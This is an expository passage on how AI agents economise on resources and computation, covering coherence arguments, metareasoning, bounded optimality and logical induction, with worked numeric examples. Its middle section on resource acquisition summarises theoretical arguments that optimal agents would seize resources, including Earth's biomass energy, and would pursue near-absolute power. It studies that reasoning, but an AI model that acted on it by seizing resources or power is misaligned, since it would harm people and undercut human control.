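Bales's point about exploiters is weaker against Omohundro than against writers who have hostile traders in mind, because nobody was exploiting the bird in Omohundro's bumper example. Bales acknowledges that ordinary events can expose an inconsistency without any adversary, but replies that this gives an AI reason to fix only the inconsistencies that such events are likely to expose. That seems right, and it matches the planning example, where the agent had good reason to correct big errors but little reason to correct small ones.

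Finally, Bales argues that even if an AI did maximize expected utility, we couldn't predict its behavior from that fact alone. Suppose an agent pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. The agent looks inconsistent, but perhaps it wants an apple at one o'clock, a banana at two, a carrot at three and an apple again at four. Any behavior fits some utility function, so predicting what an AI will do requires assumptions about what it is likely to want.

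Bales accepts part of this idea. He thinks exploitation may well push AIs toward expected-utility maximization, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to take advantage of them. He also notes that developers do most of their optimizing in a training environment, so an AI may behave most consistently in situations that resemble its training. In this respect, training is more like evolution than the far-sighted self-improvement Omohundro describes.

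### When is going in circles a waste?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised an earlier version of Bales's last objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He points out that the usual theorems apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment, which cover the choices it would make if offered them. The argument about AI uses these theorems to draw conclusions about an agent's behaviour over time, and Ngo doubts that "coherent", the usual word for consistent in this sense, has a useful meaning there.

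His example is a traveler who pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 to go on to Berkeley, and 50 to return to San Francisco. The traveler has wasted 150 dollars if they care only about where they end up, but not necessarily if they care about the journey as a whole.

Ngo argues that requiring a coherent agent to care only about the state of the world at each moment rules out reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. In the final year, there may be no record of whether anyone read it in earlier years. The traveler also never returns to exactly the same state, since they are older each time. But if agents can care about whole histories, no behavior is incoherent. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in these two definitions of coherence, though he stood by the broad point.

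In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) replies that coherence depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on what it does. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that includes morning classes, and later accepts a one-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays 6 dollars a week for a membership worse than the original.

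An observer could invent a goal that this sequence serves perfectly. But if the program actually prefers its owner to have more money and a better membership, and weights these preferences differently each time it compares two offers, it is failing by its own standards. It then has a reason to change, if it can notice the problem, and its developers have a similar reason to change it. Grace argues that such changes would usually leave the program's aims much the same but make it less wasteful in pursuing them.

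Grace's reply works only if the program contains something like preferences that we can distinguish from its behavior, and she acknowledges that it isn't clear how to identify them. She also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, since people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Researchers have to measure how inconsistent today's AI systems are.

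Yudkowsky has another reply, based on relative efficiency. He concedes on Arbital that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if an AI goes in circles only where avoiding them is too hard to work out, humans probably won't spot the circles either, so the AI will look coherent to them. The AI could still be losing a great deal.

This dispute means that nobody can tell whether an agent is wasting resources without some idea of its goal. For example, fuel consumption alone doesn't show whether a driver is lost or sightseeing.

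### Getting more instead of using less

An agent that is short of a resource can use it more carefully or try to get more. Omohundro lists a drive to acquire resources alongside the drive to use them efficiently. At the margin, a rational agent will do whichever takes fewer resources for the same gain.

Suppose an agent runs 100 computers that cost $1,500 each, and it needs 10% more output. Ten more computers would cost $15,000, and rewriting its software to run 10% faster would cost $20,000, so it buys the computers. With 1,000 computers, it would need 100 more, which would cost $150,000, while the rewrite would still cost $20,000. If we ignore running costs, the rewrite is cheaper when the agent has more than 133 computers. If computers cost $150 each, that threshold would rise to 1,333.

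Acquiring resources can make an agent more efficient later, because a better method is worth more when it applies to a larger operation. But the agent has less reason to be efficient when resources are easy to get. Timing can also favor acquisition, since, as Self-Aware Systems points out, an agent that claims resources early gets to use them for longer and keeps others from taking them. The agent may do well to claim a mine before improving its own software, because a rival could take the mine but usually can't take away the chance to improve the software.

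*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical model of how an agent acquires resources. The model divides the universe into regions. The agent uses resources to act in each region, and some actions produce new resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that produces new resources in a region and leaves the agent with everything it put in, as when solar panels generate at least as much energy as was used to build them.

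Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, but the resources from a cheap lunch there would let it carry out a better plan elsewhere than it otherwise could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region. The same holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

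Their toy example is a universe made of bits. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy and destroys it, while changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in its favorite region, which contains eight 0s. Using only that region, it can burn four bits and change the other four, leaving four 1s. If it instead burns eight bits in a region it doesn't care about, it can change all eight 0s to 1s.

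In this toy universe the agent can't learn to change a bit for less energy, so acquiring resources is the only way to do better. The general model is more flexible, because techniques and machines count as resources too. An agent might obtain a better engine or more fuel, and the theorems give no reason to expect one over the other. They show that a perfect maximizer will pursue a net gain if one is available. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model may be of little use for predicting which strategies a limited agent would find.

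They also argue that resources on Earth would be worth taking even if space held far more. A square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds around 100 million joules on average. A powerful AI would leave this energy alone only if collecting it took more resources than it yielded, or if the AI cared about what was there. The AI has less reason to economize when energy is easier to collect.

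In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney asks what we can predict about an agent whose goals are unknown. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option extends this range in every direction, an expected-utility maximizer will almost certainly choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to get it. Extra money, energy or computing power might come close to extending the range this way, but so might a way of getting more work from the same energy. The result therefore supports using resources efficiently as much as it supports acquiring more of them.

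Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of such options by power can predict what every kind of agent will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, with a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and dislikes the fourth should take the first option, which guarantees a good result, because the second leaves a one in six chance of the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second option, which gives it a half chance of that outcome instead of a third.

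An agent may avoid running out of resources by using them carefully, but it might gain far more by taking a risk to acquire new ones. An agent whose goals are easy to satisfy will tend to economize, while one that wants something rare and difficult will be more willing to gamble.

Tarsney expects predictions to be more reliable for an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it chose. Most expected-utility maximizers would find such a chance very attractive unless their prospects were already excellent or the attempt required great sacrifices. An AI in that position could use most of its energy in the attempt without wasting any, provided the chance of success justified using that much.

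## Deciding when to stop thinking

An agent that divides its computing time between planning and checking should stop adjusting the split once the next adjustment would take more computing time than the improvement is worth. I. J. Good applied the same reasoning to thinking in general. In 1971 he distinguished perfect, or "type I", rationality from type II rationality, which means maximizing expected utility after accounting for the resources deliberation uses. Savage's example of a gambler who has to bet on a remote digit of π illustrates the difference, because guessing is type II rational whenever computing the digit would cost more than the gambler could win.

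Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes what type II rationality would mean for a chess program with a fixed time for each move. The program would carry out the series of calculations that leads to the best move it could find in that time. This is still very demanding, because the program has to pick the right calculations before their results are available.

### What one more computation is worth

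Our house buyer values the plain house at 60 and the house on the slope, which has a 70% chance of sound foundations, at 62. Suppose the seller has handed her a soil report, and working through it would tell her for certain whether the foundations are sound. If they are, she will buy the house on the slope and get 80. If they aren't, she will buy the plain one and get 60. On average that gives her 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74, which is 12 more than she expects now. If the work takes a weekend that is worth 5 points to her, its net value is 7.

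This net value is the value of computation. Write $EU(a)$ for the expected utility of action $a$ on the agent's present beliefs, and $EU(a \mid r)$ for its expected utility once computation $c$ has produced the result $r$. If the agent will act straight after the computation, then

$$VOC(c) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_a EU(a \mid r)\right] - \max_a EU(a) - \text{cost}(c).$$

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), the AI researchers Russell and Wefald derived a formula of this kind for a single step of search in a game. Reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop is called metareasoning. Ideally, the agent repeatedly performs the computation with the highest value and updates its beliefs, until no remaining computation has a positive value.

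A computation that can't change the decision is worth nothing, however much the agent learns from it. If the plain house were worth 85, the buyer would choose it whatever the soil report implied, and the weekend would be wasted. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that an agent that always picks the most informative computation can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the value available. For example, suppose another buyer is choosing between two houses, one worth 0.1 points more than the other, and has no idea which. Finding out would remove one bit of uncertainty, as much as seeing how a fair coin landed, while working through the soil report would remove only 0.88 bits. But the soil report is worth 12 points and finding out which house is better is worth only 0.05, before subtracting the time each takes.

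The formula above covers only one step of computation, so its result can differ greatly from a computation's full value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the full value as the expected improvement from performing the computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for everything the agent goes on to compute.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

An agent can cut its thinking short only if it has a usable answer when it stops. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that would eventually find the right move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long. Anyone who interrupts it before it finishes gets no move.

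The term "anytime algorithm" comes from work by Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy in the 1980s. It describes an algorithm that always has an answer ready and improves it over time. Many chess programs work this way. They search one move ahead and note the best move, then start again and search two moves ahead, then three, until time runs out. The program can therefore stop at almost any moment and still play a sensible move. If every position allows 30 moves and the program checks them all, the earlier searches together add only about 3% to the work of the last one.

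### How many samples to take

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options and starts with no idea which is better. Choosing correctly is worth 1 and choosing wrongly is worth 0. The agent can run simulations, each of which independently points to the better option with probability 0.7, and it follows the majority. With three simulations, all three point to the better option with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the agent chooses correctly with probability 0.784.

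| Samples | Accuracy | Net value at 0.05 a sample | Net value at 0.02 a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.634 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.587 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.524 | 0.734 |

If each sample takes 0.05 off the net value, going from one sample to three adds 0.084 to the accuracy but 0.10 to the deduction, so one sample is the best of these sizes. A person who decides after very few samples therefore isn't necessarily being careless. If each sample takes off only 0.02, five samples are best, with a net value of 0.737 against 0.680 for one.

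Suppose the agent decides when to stop by looking only one sample ahead, which takes little computation. The first sample raises its accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7, so the agent takes it. A second sample can't help by itself. If it agrees with the first, the agent keeps its choice. If it disagrees, each option has one vote and the agent can only guess, so its accuracy is still 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70. The agent stops because a second sample would lower its expected score by the 0.02 deducted for each sample. It therefore misses the benefit of taking a second and third sample together, which would have raised its accuracy by 0.084 for a deduction of 0.04.

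The agent makes this mistake every time it faces the problem, and anyone who works through the table can predict it. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove in *Selecting Computations* that when every computation carries the same penalty, an agent that looks only one step ahead never continues when it should stop. It may stop when it should continue, however, because it often takes more than one computation to change its choice. An AI model that keeps reasoning long after it has settled on an answer makes the opposite mistake.

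Always taking five samples isn't ideal either, because the last two can't change the majority if the first three agree. A better rule is to keep sampling until one option leads by a set number of votes. If the agent waits for a lead of three, its accuracy is 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027) = 0.927, and it needs 6.4 samples on average. With a deduction of 0.02 per sample, the net value is 0.799, and no other rule does better. Even with a deduction of 0.05, waiting for a lead of two gives 0.672, slightly more than the 0.650 from a single sample.

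With the smaller deduction per sample, the agent that looks one step ahead therefore scores 0.119 less per decision than it would with the better rule. If finding that rule takes as much computing as 100 samples, which would deduct 2, the shortfall is wasteful only for an agent that will face the problem at least 17 times.

The best rule can look wasteful too. Knowing the right answer from the start would be worth 0.5 more than guessing, which justifies at most 25 samples. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy never takes more than that on average, but an agent waiting for a lead of three will take more than 25 samples about once in 250 decisions. If the votes are level after 24 samples, the agent is back where it began, and continuing makes just as much sense as starting did, because it can't recover the samples it has already taken.

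Looking one step ahead can still work well in practice. Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption behind it does not hold in general, but they used it in a program that plays the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions, even though both programs scored positions the same way.

### Deciding how to decide

The sampling problem is small enough to solve by hand. In larger problems, choosing computations well itself takes a lot of computation. Tuisov notes that finding the ideal allocation is generally as hard as the original search, and Russell and Subramanian say it is often harder.

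Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that three basic versions of the task are at least NP-hard, so a fast method for any of them would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In one version, an agent divides a fixed amount of time among several problems, each with its own anytime algorithm. Suppose a program has ten minutes to improve some delivery routes. Six minutes of work would shorten one route by seven miles, and five minutes each would shorten two others by five miles each. The first route offers the most miles per minute, but if the program starts there, it can't finish either of the others and saves seven miles instead of ten. When an agent divides time between planning and checking, and each extra hour gains slightly less than the one before, it can find the best split by moving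 one hour at a time. That method fails when the gains come in jumps, as they do with the routes.

Some versions of the problem are much easier. Suppose an agent is choosing between an option with a known success rate and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and it can test the second option by simulation. Hay and colleagues show that if each simulation lowers utility by 0.01, the best policy never runs more than 22 simulations. The time needed to compute the policy grows only with the square of 1/c, where c is the utility lost per simulation. For harder cases, researchers have mostly used approximations or studied small problems, according to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024).

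An agent that wants to economize on thinking therefore has to think about how to economize. In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, the economist Conlisk (1996) writes $P$ for the original problem and $F(P)$ for the problem of how much thought to give it. Solving $F(P)$ also takes thought, which creates a third problem, $F(F(P))$, and so on without end. An agent that took full account of the resources that thinking uses would have to deal with all of these problems.

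Conlisk advises economists to stop at $F(P)$. In his model, the agent starts with a rule of thumb that takes no effort to use. More effort moves its decision toward the perfect one, with some randomness. The agent should stop when the expected gain from another unit of effort equals its cost, a condition that William Baumol and Richard Quandt called "optimal imperfection" in 1964.

Conlisk acknowledges that an agent unable to solve $P$ has no obvious way to solve $F(P)$, which is often more complicated. Agents might learn the right amount of effort from experience, as Simon's seller learns what price to accept, but only over a long series of problems that all call for the same effort. Conlisk concludes that stopping at $F(P)$ may be no more than a practical compromise, though it is better than ignoring the resources that thinking uses.

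Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tries to complete the regress instead of cutting it off. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, so it has all the information it needs, but it doesn't know what that information implies. It could test the number, look for a quicker test, or buy a book of algorithms, and it may be unsure how well any of these would work.

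Lipman keeps adding such options and uncertainties to the description of the problem until adding more makes no difference. An ordinary infinite sequence of additions doesn't always reach that point, but he proves that a longer, transfinite sequence always does. The economist modeling the agent constructs this sequence. The agent doesn't have to think through it and takes the option that seems best among those it perceives.

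This removes a contradiction that had troubled economists, who wanted to assume that an agent with limited abilities nevertheless picks the best way to decide. But Lipman means the best way as the agent perceives it, and its perceptions can be totally wrong. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the number is prime. The second option is then worth $80 on average, so without a test the agent should take the $100. With a test, it would get $100 if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't, or $140 on average. If the agent believes that testing would take a week, and a week is worth more than $40 to it, it will skip the test. A laptop can actually test a 500-digit number in less than a second. The agent has still chosen optimally in Lipman's model, even though running the test would have earned it another $40 on average.

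Thorstad (2022) objects in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* that long chains of decision problems have little to do with the problems that limited agents actually face. Each new level takes much more thought to solve, and the benefits soon shrink. He also objects to calling an action rational just because it came from a sensible way of deciding. In one example, someone wants a hotel room under $150 and within five miles of a conference, and takes the first that meets all her requirements. She may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Thorstad proposes judging actions separately from the deliberation behind them, so her search rule can be reasonable even though the booking is a mistake.

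The shrinking benefits also limit the harm the regress can do. In the sampling example, the agent nets 0.799 with the best rule, and no amount of thought at any level could get it more than 1. Further thinking about how to think is therefore worth at most 0.201 per decision, and an agent that knows this can refuse to spend more than that on it. It can then stop without solving the whole regress, though it can't be sure it has stopped at the best point, because finding out would take more thought.

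### Putting a price on information

Some models penalize an agent for how much information it uses, instead of listing its computations. The economist Christopher Sims developed one such model, rational inattention, in 2003. In it, people choose what to attend to because they can process only a limited amount of information. In his lectures, the economist Mark Dean groups it with Simon's work, as a model that adds the cost of acquiring or processing information to the ordinary theory of choice. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun later proposed a closely related model for agents in general. The agent starts from a default policy and is penalized for departing from it.

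The default policy gives the probability $p_0(a)$ that the agent would choose each action $a$ without any thought. The agent then picks new probabilities $p(a)$ to maximize

$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the agent keeps to its default and grows as the agent moves away from it. $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of divergence, so it is high when thinking takes a lot of resources.

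At the best policy, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. Adding probability to action $a$ changes the total at the rate $U(a) - \lambda \ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} - \lambda$, so this rate has to be the same for every action. Solving for $p(a)$, and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{U(b)/\lambda}}.$$

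This is a softmax rule, a softened version of always taking the maximum. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the agent almost always picks the best action, provided its default gives that action a nonzero probability. As $\lambda$ grows, the agent's behavior approaches its default. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the same kind of rule from rational inattention, but in their version the default comes from the agent's own optimal behavior, averaged over all the situations it might face.

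If there are two actions and the default is a coin toss, the agent picks the worse one with probability $1/(1 + e^{\Delta/\lambda})$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their utilities. Suppose our buyer's $\lambda$ is 10 points.

| Difference between the houses | Chance of picking the worse one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 45% | 0.9 points |
| 10 points | 27% | 2.7 points |
| 20 points | 12% | 2.4 points |
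| 50 points | 0.7% | 0.3 points |

Small errors are common because preventing them isn't worth the thought. If the houses differ by 2 points, tossing a coin loses one point on average. Thinking enough to be certain of picking the better house would lose her $10 \times \ln 2$, or about 6.9 points. The first small improvement on a coin toss takes very little thought, though, so she thinks until she has a 55% chance of picking the better house and then stops.

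Her average loss is greatest when the difference is about 13 points, which is large enough to matter but too small to justify much thought. Even then, she loses only 2.8 points on average, or 0.28 times $\lambda$. If thinking takes a tenth of the resources, $\lambda$ and the largest average loss both fall to a tenth. This supports the view that agents with abundant computing power will lose little on any one decision, at least when their default gives each option a fair chance.

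A lopsided default does more harm. If the buyer would pick the plain house out of habit 99 times in 100, the house on the slope would have to be 46 points better before she was as likely to buy it. Nearly all her mistakes would favor the plain house, so a friend who knew her habits could predict them.

Applying the softmax formula directly requires the utility of every action, and an agent that knew all of those could pick the best. But the agent can follow the rule without listing its options. It draws an option from its default and accepts it with probability $e^{(U-T)/\lambda}$, where $T$ is a target at least as high as the best utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. This resembles satisficing, except that the agent sometimes accepts options below its aspiration level. If two houses have utilities of 60 and 62, a buyer with a target of 62 and a $\lambda$ of 10 accepts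 the plain house 82% of the time she draws it and needs 1.1 draws on average. With a $\lambda$ of 1, she accepts it 14% of the time and needs 1.8 draws. She still has to set the target, which is as difficult as choosing an aspiration level. If she sets it too high, her choice probabilities stay the same but she searches for longer.

The amount of information in an answer can also be a poor guide to the work needed to find it. A laptop can tell in under a second whether a 500-digit number is prime, but no existing computer may be able to tell whether its smallest prime factor ends in a 1. Both are yes-or-no questions, so a model with a single $\lambda$ assigns them the same penalty.

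## Formal standards for agents with limited computation

Russell and Subramanian ask which of the programs that a particular machine can run would do best in a particular environment. They do not add a separate penalty for computation, so slow thinking counts against a program only through its effects, such as a lost chess game or an unsorted letter.

### Judging programs instead of actions

Russell and Subramanian compare this standard with three older ones: perfect rationality, calculative rationality and metalevel rationality. Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually return the action that would have been best when it started thinking, so a house buyer who works out in June which house she should have bought in March would meet it. Metalevel rationality, their name for one reading of Good's type II rationality, requires the agent to carry out the best series of computations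 for each decision but doesn't count the computation needed to choose that series.

A chess program that takes far too long to find the right move is calculatively rational, but it would lose on time in a tournament. A perfectly rational player would have to choose equally well before its clock ran out, and Russell and Subramanian say that no possible program can do this.

Their alternative is bounded optimality. Let $M$ be the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ the set of environments it might face, each with a probability $p(E)$. Write $H(l, M, E)$ for everything that happens in environment $E$ when $M$ runs program $l$, and $U$ for the utility of that history. The value of the program is

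$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(H(l, M, E)),$$

and a bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

The history includes any time the program spends deciding how long to think, so how long to spend on that decision is not a separate problem. Some program always meets the standard, because a computer can hold only a finite number of programs. With 8 megabytes of memory, it can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$. Only a small fraction of these play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results in a given tournament. Finding that program is much harder than showing that it exists.

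The utility function belongs to whoever judges the program, and the program doesn't need to contain it. The best program may be a jumble of special rules. Russell and Subramanian mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's similar conclusion that the best procedure for choosing a philosophy department's PhD students may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a letter-sorting machine. It scans the zip code on each letter, and a neural network works out which bin the letter should go to. Larger networks are more accurate but take longer. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, and the machine must then use the best answer it has or send the current letter to a reject bin.

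A simplified version shows why the best program might use more than one network. Suppose the machine has a quick network that takes one second and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one that takes four seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds.

| Program | Letters rejected | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Quick network only | 10% | 54% |
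| Slow network only | 40% | 54% |
| Quick, then slow | 10% | 69% |

If the machine runs both, it has the quick answer after one second and the slow one after five. The next letter arrives after the quick answer but before the slow one in 40% of cases, and after both in 50%, so the machine sorts 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 69% of letters correctly.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a larger version with 40 networks, which took 1 to 40 seconds each. A network that ran for $t$ seconds was right with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$, or 59% after one second and 99% after five. They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule chose a network that would finish in time for 50% of letters, and the other chose one that would finish in time for 90%.

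The best sequence and the best single network both did best overall when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate the sequence did about 7% better than the single network, with no extra computing power. The 90% rule did badly when the average gap between letters was less than about three seconds, and the 50% rule did badly when it was more than five seconds. The best sequence gained most over the best single network when arrival times were very irregular. With a fixed, known deadline it would gain nothing, because the machine should then run the most accurate network that can finish in time.

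If a sorter uses only its best single network, the 7% is waste because the owner can easily remove it. Russell and Subramanian give a method for finding the best sequence of networks. The method's running time grows with the square of the number of networks times their total running time. For 40 networks with a total running time of 820, that is 40² × 820, or about 1.3 million steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

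### No waste, but plenty of errors

A bounded-optimal agent has no waste relative to its machine and environment, because no other program that the machine can run would do better on average. This is true by definition, so it isn't evidence that capable agents are efficient, since real agents may not be bounded-optimal or even close to it.

A bounded-optimal agent can also make many mistakes. In the two-network example, the best program rejects 10% of letters and sends another 21% to the wrong bin. Some of its errors may be easy to predict. Suppose the slow network always mistakes a 7 with a bar through it for a 1. A postal clerk would soon notice, so the machine isn't efficient relative to the clerk. But if a network that could read these sevens were right 92% of the time and took five seconds instead of four, the machine would sort only 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 67% of letters correctly,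 compared with 69% if it keeps making the mistake.

The best program also depends on the environment. If the post office fed in a letter exactly every 4.5 seconds, the slow network alone would get 90% right. The old sequence would get only 60%, because the slow network in that sequence would never finish in time.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that bounded optimality moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer. The definition counts the computation the program does when it runs, but not the computation needed to design it. An agent that redesigns itself has to do both, and a program that spends years searching for a slightly better version of itself may do worse over its lifetime than one that doesn't search.

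It is sometimes feasible to get close to the best program. Russell and Subramanian consider a sorter that learns its networks from examples. Suppose each network is at most one percentage point less accurate than the best one with the same running time, and the sorter's estimate of each network's accuracy is also off by at most one point. They prove that the resulting program then falls at most three points short of the bounded-optimal one. However, this result relies on the program being a simple sequence of networks, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a wider range of programs.

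### Optimal up to a constant factor

For that reason, Russell and Subramanian also propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine running $k$ times as fast. A program $l$ qualifies if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every other program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

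$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n).$$

In other words, the program, run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, does at least as well as any program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex cases. Computer scientists judge algorithms in much the same way. They care whether the time to sort a list grows like $n \log n$ or $n^2$, but usually ignore constant factors, partly because these change from one computer to another.

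The constant can allow a lot of waste. If a program that meets the strict standard in every environment is changed to sit idle for 999 of every 1,000 steps, it still qualifies with $k = 1{,}000$, because it behaves exactly as before on a machine 1,000 times as fast. How much the idling matters depends on the task. A planner that needs about 100 times as many steps for each extra move it looks ahead would lose only a move or two of lookahead. The mail sorter's quick network would take 1,000 seconds, so every letter would end up in the reject bin.

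The other constant, $n_0$, is the level of complexity below which a program may fail. A program for chess on boards of any size could resign every game on a board with fewer than a million squares, including ordinary chess, and still qualify. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that met the standard "unless k were enormous", but the definition sets no limit on k.

The constant can be small, as it is for a program designed for unknown deadlines. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. Suppose a machine has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and it must answer at a random moment in the next ten seconds. Running the first procedure and then the second scores 0.25 on average, and no other sequence scores more. The program runs the first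 procedure twice and then starts the third, which it can't finish in time, so it scores only 0.16. On a machine four times as fast, it has the answer worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds and scores more than the best sequence on the original machine.

Other all-purpose methods have far larger constants. Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, runs every possible program at once and checks any answers they produce. As Sunehag (2026) notes in *From Grind to Grasp*, it divides running time among the programs according to their length. In the usual version, each extra bit halves a program's share, so universal search takes up to about $2^\ell$ times as long as an $\ell$-bit program that solves the problem would take alone.

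For a given type of problem, $2^\ell$ is a constant, so universal search counts as optimal in the ordinary sense whenever there is a fastest program and answers are quick to check. Russell and Subramanian prove that any method optimal in this sense is also asymptotically bounded-optimal on tasks that reward only a correct answer and reward it more the sooner it comes. But if the right program is 100 bits long, about as much data as 12 characters of text, and takes 1,000 steps, universal search could need $10^{33}$ steps to get the same answer. Drexler's cube, at $10^{19}$ operations per second, would take about 4 million years to run them.

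In 2002 Marcus Hutter published an algorithm that replaces most of this factor with a fixed delay. It searches for proofs that some program solves the problem within a certain time, and runs the program with the shortest proven time limit. On large enough problems it takes only about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof. But the delay roughly doubles with each bit in the length of the proof, so a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, would make the delay longer than $10^{300}$ steps. An agent that ran forever could ignore this delay, but no physical machine could finish that many steps.

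### Keeping the results of earlier work

Universal search looks less wasteful if the agent keeps the program it finds, because it then searches only once. Sunehag's October 2026 paper builds a theory around such savings. It measures the work an agent needs to reach a given level of performance using what it has already stored, and separately measures the work it took to build that store.

In one example, an agent receives a string of ones and zeros one bit at a time and has to report after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. If it starts from scratch each time, the report after $n$ bits takes $n + 1$ steps. If it remembers its last answer and its place in the string, each report takes two steps. For 100 reports, the total is 200 steps instead of 5,150.

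A short method can save as much computation as a stored answer. Sunehag describes a row of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell becomes 0 if it matches its right-hand neighbor and 1 if it doesn't. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, as 1,024 is, the result depends only on the starting values of that cell and the cell that many places to its right. An agent that knows this can scan across 1,025 cells and compare the first and last. Simulating every step is wasteful only if the agent will use the shortcut often enough to save at least as much computation as discovering it takes.

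Keeping results can also waste computation. Suppose a stored result saves one unit of work on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and maintaining it takes 0.01 units per task. After 1,000 tasks, the result has saved 10 units and maintenance has used 10. After 2,000, the result has saved 11 and maintenance has used 20, so the agent should have deleted it.

Sunehag therefore compares complete plans over a series of tasks, counting the information they take in, the work of building and maintaining resources, the work on the tasks, and storage. An agent that seems to be wasting effort on its current task may be building something that will save more effort later. Bounded optimality allows for these later savings if the utility function covers the agent's whole life. The mail sorter couldn't benefit from such preparation, because it clears its memory after every letter.

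The agent still has to find methods worth keeping. Sunehag describes a search that tries every routine up to a certain length on a set of practice tasks and keeps the one that needs the least total work. Because a known method is among the candidates, the chosen routine never needs more work than that method on the practice tasks, though it may need more on future tasks. The search also has many routines to try, about two billion if the limit is 30 bits.

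### Beliefs that nobody can exploit forever

Finding the best program requires knowing what each program would do, a question of logic that a limited agent often can't settle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoning about such questions. It describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a slow process proves theorems one after another.

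"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price. If a reasoner gives a statement a 50% chance of being true, it has to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Traders look for mistakes in these prices. Each trader must follow a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, and its trades can't jump in response to a tiny change in price. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

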